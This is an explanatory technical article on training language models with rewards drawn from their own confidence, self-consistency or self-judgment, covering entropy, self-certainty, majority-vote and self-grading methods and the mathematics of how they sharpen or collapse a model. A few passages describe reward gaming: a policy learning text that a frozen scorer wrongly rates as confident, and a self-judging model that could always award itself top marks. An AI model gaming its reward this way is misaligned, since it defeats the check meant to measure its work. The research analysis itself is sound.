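# Reinforcement learning from a language model's own confidence or self-judgment

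## What it means for a model to supply its own reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, the behaviour is a written response and the score, or reward, is a single number for that response. The number usually comes from outside the model, from people comparing responses or a program checking an answer against a known solution. Researchers have also tried to get it from the model itself, using its confidence in a response, how often several of its responses agree, or the grade it writes when prompted to judge its own work. Self-reward training is the umbrella term for any training that computes the reward from the model's own probabilities, samples or judgments, with no outside answer key.

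### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network takes in the prompt and everything written so far, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes this process in the terms of reinforcement learning. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy, meaning the rule that gives each possible action its probability. Multiplying the token probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response, so the policy also defines a probability distribution over complete responses, written π(y | x) for a response y to a prompt x.

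Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Suppose only three tokens are possible at some step, with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼. Weighting the logarithm of each inverse probability by the probability itself gives

H = ½·log₂ 2 + ¼·log₂ 4 + ¼·log₂ 4 = 1.5 bits.

If the probabilities were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 instead, the entropy would be about 0.16 bits. Low entropy is one common meaning of "confident" for a model. Entropy describes only the shape of the distribution, so it can be low even when the model puts 98% of its probability on a wrong digit. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods that need little human feedback, warns against treating either low entropy or a high response probability as the chance that a response is correct, unless something further ties that measure to correctness.

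A model samples its responses at random, so the same prompt can yield different responses on different runs. For example, a model asked "What is 17 × 24?" four times might answer 398 three times and 408, the correct answer, once. Most of the training methods covered here start from a small batch of responses like this one.

### How a reward changes the model

The basic procedure is the policy gradient. The training program samples a response, obtains its reward, subtracts a baseline (roughly, the reward one would expect for that prompt), and adjusts the network's weights so that the log-probability of the response rises in proportion to the difference. As a formula, with θ for the weights, r for the reward and b for the baseline:

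∇J(θ) = E[ (r(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The left side is the direction to move the weights, and E is an average over sampled responses. The update makes responses more likely if they score above the baseline and less likely if they score below it. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* that subtracting the baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing the average direction.

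When the reward arrives only at the end of a response, every token usually gets the same credit. Training therefore reinforces a lucky guess and the muddled reasoning before it as much as it would reinforce a sound derivation.

Methods differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older standard, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes less compute because it doesn't train a second network. For each question, the program samples a group of responses (64 in that work) and scores them. It then subtracts the group's average score, which serves as the baseline, from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

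For the four answers to 17 × 24, an answer key gives the correct response a reward of 1 and the others 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the normalized reward is +1.73 for the correct response and −0.58 for each wrong one. If the reward instead goes to the most common answer in the group, the three responses ending in 398 get +0.58 each and the correct one gets −1.73. The update rule is the same, but it now pushes the model equally hard in the opposite direction.

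The model learns nothing from a group of responses that all score the same, because none differs from the average. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in and around the business of building training tasks. Several said that a useful task needs a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

Both PPO and GRPO limit how far a single update can move the policy. Training commonly also adds a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities diverge from those of a reference model, usually the starting model.

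*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains a model on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. DPO adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop.

### Where the number comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of responses, and a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences. Its predictions then serve as rewards for many more responses than the raters could read. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a variant that keeps the same training objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function. A verifiable reward comes from comparing an answer with a known solution, running a program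 against tests, or passing a proof to a proof checker. People still do much of the work, mostly preparing the tasks and answer keys, but nobody has to read the responses.

Self-reward training changes the source of the reward again, and the rest of the training can stay the same. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced the external reward in GRPO with a measure of the model's confidence. This is a certainty reward, meaning one computed from the model's token probabilities. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, distinguish certainty rewards from those based on agreement, like the majority vote in the multiplication example. They do not analyze a further kind, the self-judgment reward, in which the model reads and grades its own responses. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding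 Language Models*, trained a model this way, using its grades to supply the preferences for DPO.

A method can use no human labels and still not be self-rewarding. He and colleagues also describe training that rewards a model for predicting the next stretch of an existing document. The document is an outside check that can show the prediction to be wrong, whereas a majority vote among the model's own samples provides no such check. Human choices still enter self-reward training through the prompts. Zhao and colleagues trained on 7,500 competition-style mathematics problems without showing the algorithm the solutions, but people had written the problems and made sure they had definite answers.

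Self-supplied rewards attract interest partly because they could save money. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a training task at $200 to $2,000, though an unusually complex software engineering task could cost $20,000. That price covers both the prompt and the grader, and sometimes exclusive rights, so a lab that stopped paying for answer keys would save only part of it on each task. The lab could also train on questions that nobody has answered.

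The more ambitious reason for a model to supply its own reward is that people may not be skilled enough to supply it. Yuan and colleagues argue that a reward model built from human preferences may never exceed human performance, and that superhuman systems will need superhuman feedback. He and colleagues expect reliable answers to become harder to obtain as models match or surpass experts in specialised fields.

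This second argument requires a model's confidence, or its agreement with itself, to remain informative on exactly those problems where people cannot easily tell whether it has. The argument is also weaker where mechanical checks exist, since a proof checker can accept a proof that no human could have found, and tests can check a program. Self-reward is most clearly useful for open-ended work, where neither check is available. But majority voting needs answers that a program can compare, and He and colleagues point out that many general tasks do not produce them. Mathematics has therefore been a natural place to test self-reward, because researchers can withhold the answers during training and then use them to measure the results.

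### Rewards and evaluators

A model can supply its own reward without having anything inside it that judges its work as it writes. In the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* describes, the training program samples a group of responses, scores them, compares the scores, and then updates the weights, so the reward is computed only after the text is finished. In the procedure that *RLAIF vs. RLHF* describes, the update also treats the score relative to the baseline as a fixed number and sends no gradient back through it. The network that wrote the response never receives the reward as an input. When people use the model after training, the software does not need to compute a reward, because the effects of training are already in the weights.

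An evaluator, by contrast, is a part or state of the network that carries an estimate of how good or correct the current response is. It steers generation if the estimate affects what the model writes next, which one could test by changing only the estimate and seeing whether the continuation changes. An evaluator can also exist without steering generation. For example, a pattern of internal activity might reliably appear when a problem is too hard for the model. Researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a network's activations, to predict wrong answers from that pattern, even if removing the pattern would not change what the model writes.

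Rewarding a response need not create an evaluator of either sort. When the update reinforces the response that ended in 408, it strengthens whatever computation produced that response, perhaps a more reliable way of carrying a digit. Enough of these updates make the model better at multiplication without requiring any part of the network to represent whether the answer is right. But if some responses succeeded because an internal check caught a mistake partway through, the same update would strengthen that check. The policy-gradient formula allows both outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what the network was already computing before training. An evaluator found after training may therefore well have been there from the start.

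Some standard components of training can be mistaken for an evaluator inside the policy. PPO's value network estimates, at each token, how well a response is likely to score, but it is usually a separate model, and its estimates are used for the baseline, not to choose the next token. The subtitle of the DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues calls the language model "secretly a reward model". The reward in question is, up to a scaling factor, the logarithm of a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. Anyone can compute this ratio for any two language models that assign probabilities to the same text, so its existence is no evidence that either model contains an estimate of quality.

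The cases are harder when the reward does come from the model. A certainty reward uses probabilities that the network produces as it writes. But the reward is an average over the finished response, which is calculated outside the network and which the training program then compares with the averages of other responses. In self-judgment, the model grades the finished response in a separate pass, with grading instructions in its prompt. Yuan and colleagues found that their training improved both the model's grading and its ability to follow instructions, so the same weights hold both skills. Their result doesn't show whether the model uses its grading skill while it follows instructions.

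A model that has had thousands of updates in favour of confident responses will tend to produce them, and it is natural to say that the model now has confidence as a goal. The meaning of that claim depends on what a goal is. Goal realism is the view that a goal is a real internal feature of a system that causes its behaviour. Goal reductionism is the view that ascribing a goal only summarises patterns in the behaviour. Both terms come from *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay that defends reductionism. People also disagree about whether trained systems optimise for reward itself. According to the forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern has argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do produce systems that optimise for reward.

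Two questions remain about self-reward training. The first is whether it produces an evaluator inside the model that steers its output, and the second is whether it gives the model anything that deserves to be called a goal. Answering the first does not settle the second. A network could use an estimate of correctness to fix its arithmetic without pursuing anything beyond that calculation, and a reductionist could reasonably ascribe a goal to a model with no internal evaluator, provided its behaviour was consistent enough.

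## The reward signals and how each is computed

Entropy is the oldest signal in self-reward training. Researchers minimised it in image and text classifiers long before anyone used it to reward a language model, and they had already worked out which conditions the data must meet for minimising it to help.

### Entropy minimisation before language models

In 2004, Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, considered a classifier that has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. They proposed to maximise

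C = (log-likelihood of the labels) − λ · (entropy of the predictions on unlabelled examples)

The likelihood term fits the classifier to the labels. The entropy term favours confident predictions on the unlabelled examples, whichever class is predicted, and λ sets its weight. This helps only if the classes are well separated. In that case, a boundary that makes predictions uncertain for many examples is probably in the wrong place, and lowering the entropy moves it into the gap between the classes.

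In simulations where the assumption held, the entropy term cut the average error from 14.9% to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% for a classifier that had every label. Grandvalet and Bengio also tried data that violated the assumption, with the true boundary running through the middle of each cluster. Their method did about as well there as training on the labelled data alone, but only because they chose λ using held-out labelled examples, which led them to a value close to zero. A language model trained only on its own confidence has no labels for deciding whether to turn the confidence term off.

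Self-training is an older technique in which a classifier labels the examples it is confident about and then trains on those labels. Grandvalet and Bengio showed that it fits their criterion with λ = 1. *Don't fear the unlabelled* (2022) draws a similar connection for pseudo-labelling, which trains a classifier on its most likely label. This also minimises an entropy, though one that depends only on the probability of the top class. Rewarding a model's confidence is therefore closely related to training it on its own best guess.

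Entropy minimisation became less dependable with large neural networks. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) points out that a flexible network can reach low entropy by bending its decision boundary around individual data points, without improving the boundary. Entropy minimisation was later used in test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained model on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. In reinforcement learning, researchers have mostly done the opposite, adding a bonus for high entropy so that the system keeps exploring, as *Entropy Regularization* (2026) recounts.

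Language models also differ from classifiers, whose entropy is calculated over the possible answers to an input they cannot change. A language model's entropy is calculated over the possible next tokens, which often differ only in wording, and it is measured during training on text the model wrote. The model can therefore lower its entropy by becoming surer of the answer, but also by phrasing things more predictably or writing about something easier.

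### Certainty rewards

Write pₜ for the model's distribution over the vocabulary at step t, yₜ for the token drawn at that step, T for the number of tokens in the response and V for the size of the vocabulary. RENT, the method that Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, introduced, rewards low entropy at the average token:

R = −(1/T) · Σₜ H(pₜ)

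They name Tent, a test-time adaptation method for image classifiers, as the closest earlier work. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses negative entropy as the only reward, in a method called EM-RL. It tests two other variants without reinforcement learning. EM-FT treats entropy as an ordinary training loss on the model's own outputs, and EM-INF sharpens the probabilities during generation without changing the weights.

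Entropy takes in the whole distribution at each step, including the tokens the model did not draw. The sequence log-probability takes in only the drawn ones:

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ)

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* that the sum of a response's token entropies has the same expected value as the response's negative log-probability. Both signals estimate the entropy of the model's distribution over whole responses. They can still differ for a particular response, since a model sometimes draws an unlikely token from a low-entropy distribution.

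Self-certainty began as a way to choose among finished responses. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, had a model answer mathematics problems up to 64 times each and compared several confidence measures by how often the most confident response was correct. The best of them, when there were many responses to choose from, was the average divergence from the uniform distribution U, which gives every token the same probability:

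self-certainty = (1/T) · Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/(T·V)) · Σₜ Σⱼ log( V · pₜ(j) )

Here j runs over the whole vocabulary. On problems with clear final answers, picking the most self-certain response still did worse than a majority vote over the same number of responses. Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty as the reward in INTUITOR, their version of GRPO, with seven responses to each problem. A score that works well for choosing among a fixed set of responses may work badly once training has changed the responses to raise it.

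Self-certainty scores almost never tie, unlike rewards from an answer key, which often do. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a group whose scores differ only in the third decimal place produces updates as large as any other group's.

Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, derived their method, RLSC, from majority voting. Voting selects the most common output, so they calculated the probability that two independent responses are identical. This probability is Σ π(y | x)², summed over all possible responses, which equals the average of π(y | x) over sampled responses. RLSC therefore weights each response by its raw probability. One variant adds a small constant, such as 0.1, to every weight to stabilize training.

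This derivation suits short outputs better than long ones. A response of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about 10⁻²³. Two such responses will practically never match word for word, even if they reach the same answer. In the variant with an added constant of 0.1, the constant is far larger than the probability, so every long response gets almost the same weight. Equal weights on a model's own samples give an update that averages to zero, so it is unclear how much confidence contributes to training in this variant.

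RLSF ignores the reasoning and scores only the final answer. van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, take the gap between the most likely token and the runner-up, averaged over the M tokens of the answer:

c = (1/M) · Σ ( p_top − p_second )

The measure comes from a decoding method published by Wang and Zhou in 2024, which generates several solutions and keeps the one with the most confident answer. The program starts each solution with a different one of the ten most likely first tokens, then picks the most likely token at every later step. To locate the answer in a solution, it appends "So the answer is" and matches the model's continuation against the solution. It then ranks the solutions by c to create preference data, which is used either to train a reward model for PPO or for DPO.

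### Four tokens and several kinds of confidence

These measures can disagree even when the vocabulary has only four tokens. Entropy and self-certainty are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Distribution | Entropy | Self-certainty | Chance that two draws match | Top-two gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 0.48 | 0 |
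| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 0.50 | 0 |

The distribution with 0.7 on one token has a clear favourite, while the one with 0.49 on each of two tokens does not. But the second has lower entropy and about three times the self-certainty, because it gives almost no probability to the other two tokens. The chance of a match and the top-two gap are both higher for the first. If the four tokens were candidate answers to a question, a reward for low entropy or high self-certainty would be higher for a model split evenly between two answers than for one with a clear favourite.

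Self-certainty goes further in this direction than entropy does. It gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it depends heavily on how close to zero the unlikely tokens are. Cutting the two unlikely tokens from 0.01 to 0.001 nearly doubles it, to 2.42, although the model is no closer to choosing a token. A distribution with 97% on a single token scores only 2.08, although it is far more decided, as its lower entropy correctly indicates. Minimising entropy and maximising divergence from uniform both favour peaked distributions, and He and colleagues call them functionally similar, but the two measures can rank distributions in opposite orders. In a real vocabulary, with tens of thousands of tokens or more, almost all of the self-certainty sum comes from tokens the model would hardly ever write.

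### Agreement rewards

Agreement rewards use the model's answers, not its token probabilities. TTRL, introduced by Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), samples 64 responses to a question and extracts their final answers. It gives a reward of 1 to every response with the most common answer and 0 to the rest, then trains on 32 of the 64 to save computation.

Majority voting over samples, known as self-consistency, was already a common way to improve a model's accuracy without training it. In 2022, Jiaxin Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the reasoning that led to its own majority answers. TTRL repeats the vote as the model changes, so the answer it rewards can change too.

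The winning answer needs only more votes than any other, so 10 votes out of 64 may be enough if the answers are scattered. GRPO's normalization reinforces each winning response more strongly when fewer responses agree, even though the evidence for the answer is weaker. Each winning response gets a normalized reward of about +2.3 when 10 of 64 responses agree, compared with about +0.58 when 48 agree.

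Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, replace the all-or-nothing vote with a proportional one. Their method, EMPO, groups responses whose answers have the same meaning, where "same" requires that each answer imply the other. For mathematics, text-matching rules do the grouping. For free-form questions a small separate language model can do it, which extends agreement rewards to answers that a program cannot compare character by character. Each response then earns its group's share of the sample:

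r(y) = (number of responses in y's group) / (number of responses sampled)

When the responses contain only two distinct answers, as in the earlier example of 17 × 24, EMPO gives the same normalized rewards as a majority vote. If eight responses instead split four, three and one among three answers, a majority vote gives +1 to each of the four and −1 to each of the others. EMPO gives about +0.77 to each of the four, −0.26 to each of the three and −2.3 to the one. It therefore penalizes the second most common answer less than a majority vote does, and if that answer is correct, the model can keep producing it for longer.

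Raising these shares lowers the semantic entropy, which is the entropy of the distribution over groups. Other researchers had developed semantic entropy to detect when a model is making things up. Zhang and colleagues also use it to filter out questions. They skip those with very high semantic entropy, because the answers are too scattered to trust, and those with very low semantic entropy, because more training on them risks overconfidence. The upper limit removes many of the questions on which the most common answer has only a small share, and a plain vote would reinforce those answers most strongly.

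### Self-judgment rewards

Yuan and colleagues prompt the model to score its own responses out of five, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words and then a score. Because this text is sampled, the same response can get different scores, so the reward is the average of three judgments.

The program does this for four responses to each prompt. The highest and lowest scorers become a preference pair for DPO, unless their scores are equal. The pair records only which response scored higher, so a difference of a third of a point, which could be noise in a single judgment, counts as much as a difference of five points.

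The technique combines LLM-as-a-judge, an existing practice in which a language model grades other models' answers, with repeated rounds of DPO, which had previously used a fixed outside reward model for scoring. Yuan and colleagues replaced the reward model with the model being trained. They first trained it to judge on 1,630 example evaluations. An earlier version of the model wrote these evaluations, and the researchers kept only those whose scores agreed with human rankings. Human judgments therefore shaped the initial judge, although the self-reward rounds use no human grades.

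In pairwise ranking, the alternative to scoring, the prompt contains two responses and the model writes which one is better. This produces a preference pair directly. With more than two responses, the program can count how many comparisons each one wins. The model doesn't need to keep to a consistent scale, but its verdict may depend on which response comes first. When Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4 as an outside evaluator, they ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed.

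Kang and colleagues describe an existing method that asks a model to evaluate its own response and takes the probability of the token for "yes" or "no". Like a certainty reward, the result comes from token probabilities, but these are the probabilities of an answer to a question about the response's quality.

### Choices that change what the reward does

Methods that use the same measure can still train a model differently, depending in part on which model computes it. In INTUITOR, the current model scores its own responses, so the scoring changes with every update. RLSF ranks responses with a frozen copy of the model. Yuan and colleagues change the judge only between rounds, using the version trained on one round's responses to judge the next. Li and colleagues also describe a frozen copy, but they hold it fixed only within a single update, so their reward still changes as the model trains.

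With a fixed scorer, the policy can eventually learn to produce text that the scorer wrongly rates as confident, as Zhao and colleagues saw when they froze theirs. A scorer that changes along with the policy is harder to exploit in this way, but its standard can drift during training.

Another choice is whether training treats the reward as a fixed number or also adjusts the weights to change the reward directly. For entropy, Huang and colleagues show that the full gradient has two parts:

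∇H = E[ Ĥ(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ] + E[ ∇Ĥ(y) ]

Ĥ(y) is the sum of the token entropies along a sampled response, and the gradient of its expected value has two terms. Minimising with the first, the policy-gradient term, makes high-entropy responses less likely. The second term differentiates the entropy directly, and minimising with it sharpens the token distribution at every step of the sampled response. EM-RL with token entropy uses only the policy-gradient term, while EM-FT and *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) use only the direct term, so each method follows only part of the gradient of the quantity it is meant to minimise.

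The omission is harmless for some signals. With the sequence log-probability, the direct part averages to zero. With raw probability, the two parts are equal, so dropping one halves the gradient without changing its direction. For self-certainty, however, Zhao and colleagues report that direct optimisation ended in collapse, while the policy gradient trained stably under the same reward. Direct optimisation can raise confidence in good and bad responses alike, whereas the policy gradient compares responses to the same question and lowers the probability of the less confident ones.

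The effect of response length also depends on whether token log-probabilities are summed or averaged. Take one response of 100 tokens with probability 0.9 each and another of 300 tokens with probability 0.95 each. Their summed log-probabilities are about −10.5 and −15.4, so the short response scores higher. Their averages per token are −0.105 and −0.051, so the long one scores higher. A sum penalizes every extra token, which encourages short responses, whereas an average lets the model raise its score by adding easily predicted tokens. Both behaviors appear in long training runs.

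Zhao and colleagues describe the EM-RL reward as a sum over tokens, but He and colleagues list it as an average. A method can also count only some of the tokens, as RLSF does by counting only those in the answer. In tests by Prabhudesai and colleagues, confidence in the last few tokens tracked accuracy best, and confidence in the early tokens barely tracked it.

When a model judges its own responses, training could also reinforce the text of its judgments. In their self-reward rounds, Yuan and colleagues leave the justifications and scores out of the DPO pairs and train only on the responses, so any change in how the model judges is a side effect of changing the weights it uses for both responding and judging.

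A method could instead reinforce the judgment too, but it would then need a separate reward for judging well. If a judgment earned whatever score it awarded, the model could get the maximum reward by always giving a five. A separate reward would directly train the model's ability to evaluate.

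## Mathematical analyses of what these rewards favour

A few lines of algebra show what a policy gradient does when the reward for a response is its own log-probability. Take one prompt and write π(y) for the probability of the whole response y. The training program calculates log π(y) and treats it as a fixed number for the rest of the step, so the average update is

g = Σ π(y) · log π(y) · ∇log π(y) = Σ log π(y) · ∇π(y)

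The sums run over all possible responses, and the second form follows because π · ∇log π equals ∇π. The entropy of the response distribution is H = −Σ π(y) · log π(y), and the product rule gives

∇H = −Σ log π(y) · ∇π(y) − Σ ∇π(y)

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0 and the last sum vanishes. That leaves g = −∇H. The update is gradient descent on the entropy of the response distribution, although the program never computes that entropy.

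If the reward is π(y) itself, as in RLSC, the same steps give

g = Σ π(y) · ∇π(y) = ½ · ∇ Σ π(y)²

so training raises the sum of squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent responses match.

Entropy cannot fall below 0, and the sum of squared probabilities cannot rise above 1. A policy reaches either limit only by giving the same response every time, whether or not that response is correct. For 17 × 24, a policy that always writes the same derivation ending in 398 scores the same on both measures as one that always writes the same derivation ending in 408, the correct answer. Correctness can matter only if the model starts out giving more probability to right responses than to wrong ones.

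The entropy identity is exact only for the plain policy gradient and the summed log-probability. Dividing that sum by the response's length changes the gradient, but the policies that maximize the reward are still those that give a single response. This is because the average log-probability per token is at most 0, and it reaches 0 only if every token the model writes has probability 1.

### Low entropy without high probability

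He et al. group most self-generated rewards and argue that they all concentrate the policy on the responses it already makes most probable. Their argument, which they label a proof sketch, relies on a property they call reward-confidence monotonicity, meaning that a more probable response always earns more reward. Summed log-probability and raw probability have this property by definition, but token entropy, which they also include in the group, does not.

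Suppose a model begins 10% of its responses with the token A and 90% with B. After A the second token is certain, while after B it is equally likely to be either of two tokens. The three possible responses therefore have probabilities 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. A log-probability reward favours the two that begin with B. A token-entropy reward favours the one that begins with A, because its second step has zero entropy. Continued training on the token-entropy reward would move all the probability to that response, which the model originally gave only 10% of the time.

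*No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that the expected token-entropy reward equals the negative of the policy's entropy, and concludes that training on this reward minimises that entropy. The same example shows that entropy can rise first, because the policy gradient follows only part of the entropy's gradient, as the previous section explained. Training raises the share of A, and as that share goes from 10% to 20%, the entropy over responses rises from 0.95 to 1.05 nats. It falls towards zero only later, as A's share approaches 100%.

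*No Free Lunch* also argues that self-certainty lowers entropy. He et al. exempt self-certainty from their monotonicity argument because a probable response and a very improbable one can both diverge widely from uniform. Self-certainty also grows without limit as any token's probability approaches zero, even if the model stays evenly split between two other tokens.

All these rewards favour peaked distributions, but "sharpening", meaning moving probability towards responses the model already favours, best describes the log-probability and majority-voting rewards. Most of the theory concerns those two.

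### Repeated majority votes

He and colleagues analyse majority voting with a standard training objective: the expected reward minus β times the policy's divergence from a reference model. A larger β holds the policy closer to the reference. The policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

With a reward of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that answer had a share p of the responses before the update, its new share is

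p′ = p · e^(1/β) / ( p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

With β = 1 and a starting share of 0.6, the odds rise from 1.5 to about 4.1 and the share rises to 0.80. Repeating the calculation twice, each time with the updated policy as the new reference, raises the share to 0.92 and then 0.97. These shares are also the model's accuracy if the majority answer is correct. If the other 40% of responses give the correct answer, accuracy falls from 0.40 to 0.20, 0.08 and then 0.03, while the reward rises as before.

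The second and third rounds have a further effect only because the reference model changes between rounds. If the penalty always measured divergence from the starting model, the exact solution would be 0.80 in every round as long as the majority stayed the same.

He and colleagues state a theorem that the majority share converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and its share rises at every step. Those conditions are not sufficient, because a share that goes from 0.6 to 0.65 to 0.675, gaining half as much each time, rises forever but never passes 0.7. The proof in their appendix uses a stronger condition, that each real update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the exact solution. Under that condition, the share does converge to 1.

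According to the theorem, the remaining share also shrinks at a known rate, being multiplied by e^(−1/β) at each step. This rate applies to idealised updates that cover the whole distance, and even those only approach it. In the worked example, the remaining share is multiplied by 0.49, then 0.42, then 0.39, approaching 0.37. If each update covered only 1% of the distance, the remaining share would eventually take about 110 steps to halve.

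In the limiting policy, responses that end in the majority answer keep their probabilities relative to one another. The model can therefore still write many different derivations of that answer, but training raises the probability of sound and unsound ones by the same factor.

### When the runner-up wins

The condition that the majority answer never changes is harder to meet with small batches of responses. He et al. tested it on four problems with 1,024 samples per step and found that the majority never changed, but their ordinary training runs use eight.

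In *PowerFlow*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove convergence without assuming a stable majority. They remove the randomness of sampling by setting each answer's reward to its probability of winning a vote, averaged over all the batches the model might produce. Suppose the model gives answer A more often than answer B. Every possible batch in which B has more votes than A has a counterpart with the two counts exchanged, and the counterpart is more likely. A therefore has the higher expected reward, and its lead over B grows in every round. If the starting model has a single most likely answer, the policy converges to always giving that answer. Chen and colleagues note that the theorem does not cover training on the votes of actual samples.

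With actual samples, the second most likely answer can win. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, work out how often, first for a policy with a separate adjustable score for each answer. When two answers start close together, an unlucky vote can reverse their order, and later votes then reinforce the new leader. For small training steps, the probability that the runner-up wins is approximately

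P( σ · Z > gap / √η )

Here the gap is the initial difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, η is the step size, Z is a standard normal random variable and σ summarises the noise in the votes. Smaller steps favour the initial leader, because more votes contribute before either answer is far ahead. In a simulated question with ten options, eight samples per step and a step size of 0.02, the initial runner-up won 30% of the time.

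In a real network, answers share weights instead of each having a separate score, so lowering the probability of an unpopular answer can also lower that of one of the two leading answers. This effect can favour the runner-up even without any bad luck. Hwang and colleagues measured it in three models, of about 1 to 7 billion parameters, before training them on multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of which answer a model would settle on for each question were better than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards.

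Questions influence one another in the same way. When a model was trained on 64 questions together, the answer that led at the start won on 68% of them, compared with 83% when the questions did not share parameters. Hwang and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Ding, in which questions that share parameters can collapse together. Hwang and colleagues' own results cover single-letter answers, and they leave long reasoning as an open question.

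Accuracy does not always fall when the leading answer loses its lead. In one of the three models, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 of the 500 questions. Sampling noise is the model's best chance of ending up with the correct answer on those questions, but it can equally overturn a correct leading answer on others.

### What limits the sharpening

For log-probability rewards, the formula for the exact solution gives a simple result. If the frozen starting model does the scoring and also serves as the reference, the optimal policy is the starting distribution raised to a power and rescaled:

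π*(y) ∝ π_start(y)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1 the exponent is 2, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. The ranking of responses by probability stays the same, and the policy does not reach certainty unless β goes to zero.

Updating the scorer or the reference changes this. With β = 2, solving the objective exactly in each round gives these exponents:

| Model that scores | Reference model | Exponent after rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Limit |
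|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Starting | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Current | Starting | 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | 2 |
| Starting | Current | 1.5, 2, 2.5 | none |
| Current | Current | 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 | none |

A fixed reference can therefore stop the sharpening at a finite point, even when the model scores itself afresh in each round, but only if β is greater than 1. At β = 1, the exponents in the second row grow without limit (2, 3, 4 and so on). Freezing only the scorer does not stop the sharpening, because each round then sharpens the previous round's result.

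The choice of reference thus determines whether a model only becomes more likely to give the responses it already favours or ends up giving a single response. The default runs by He and colleagues have no penalty.

### Gaining accuracy without new information

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem is computational, since a model may give a good response a high score and still be unlikely to produce it. This is their reply to the standard objection that self-reward cannot teach a model anything. The objection rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, which implies that processing a model's outputs cannot create information the model did not already contain. Huang, Block and colleagues accept that implication.

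For example, suppose a model starts 40% of its responses with A and always finishes those in the same way. It starts the other 60% with B, followed by one of three equally likely endings. The response beginning with A is the most likely, at 40% against 20% for each of the others. But picking the most likely token at every step produces a response that begins with B, and random sampling misses the most likely response 60% of the time.

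Calculating the probability of a given response takes one pass through the network, but finding the most likely response can be very hard when responses are long. The problem is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method solves it efficiently for every such model. In this account, sharpening does the search during training and stores the result in the weights, so the model later produces the response directly. Once a response has more than half of the total probability, picking the most likely token at each step will always find it.

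Huang, Block and colleagues also prove how much searching is necessary. Their measure of difficulty, called coverage, is the average over prompts of

C = E[ 1 / π_start(y*) ]

where y* is the starting model's likeliest response. If that response has a probability of one in a thousand on every prompt, C is 1,000. For any method that only samples responses from the starting model and reads off their probabilities, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows in proportion to C. A simple procedure, which samples many responses to each prompt and fine-tunes the model on the likeliest, comes close to this minimum. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can sometimes do better, since it is not limited to what the starting model tends to produce.

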